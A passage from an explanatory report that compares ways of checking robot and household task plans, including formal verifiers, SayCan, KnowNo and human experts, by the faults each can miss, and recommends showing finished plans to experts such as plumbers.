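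| *VeriPlan* and *U-Define* | The user's requirements | The user | Preconditions the user doesn't know, and mistranslated rules |
| Formal models written by GPT-5 | Rules stated in ordinary language | Whoever describes the task | Faults that disappear in translation |
| SayCan | How often each skill works in a given state | The robot's training, with people judging the attempts | Conflicts with later steps, and wrong estimates |
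| KnowNo | Examples with the right answer marked | The people who mark them, and the user who answers questions | Wrong answers, unseen objects and failed actions |
| Asking an expert | Experience of the job and facts about the place | The expert, and the user who reports the facts | Faults outside the expert's field, or facts nobody reports |

Some of these methods complement each other because they catch different faults. A verifier can find the conflict between holding a mug and opening a fridge, and SayCan's estimates can show that the robot is bad at opening this kind of fridge. Simulations and the critics for robot programs can detect faults in the robot's motion. But none of them will catch a precondition that is missing from all the rules, training attempts and examples.

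An expert might recognize such a precondition, so calling a plumber is useful even after a plan has passed every automatic test. Kambhampati and colleagues cite NASA's mission planning, where each human or automated critic certifies only that it found no problem from its own point of view. A homeowner should likewise ask the expert what they have not looked at.

A homeowner will probably learn more by sending an expert the finished plan, with photographs of the place, than by asking for a list of everything that could go wrong. The professionals in the *U-Define* study could not recall all their rules on request, but they noticed mistakes when they saw them in a plan. For example, an interior designer was surprised to find a whole week set aside for installing a toilet, which normally takes a day.
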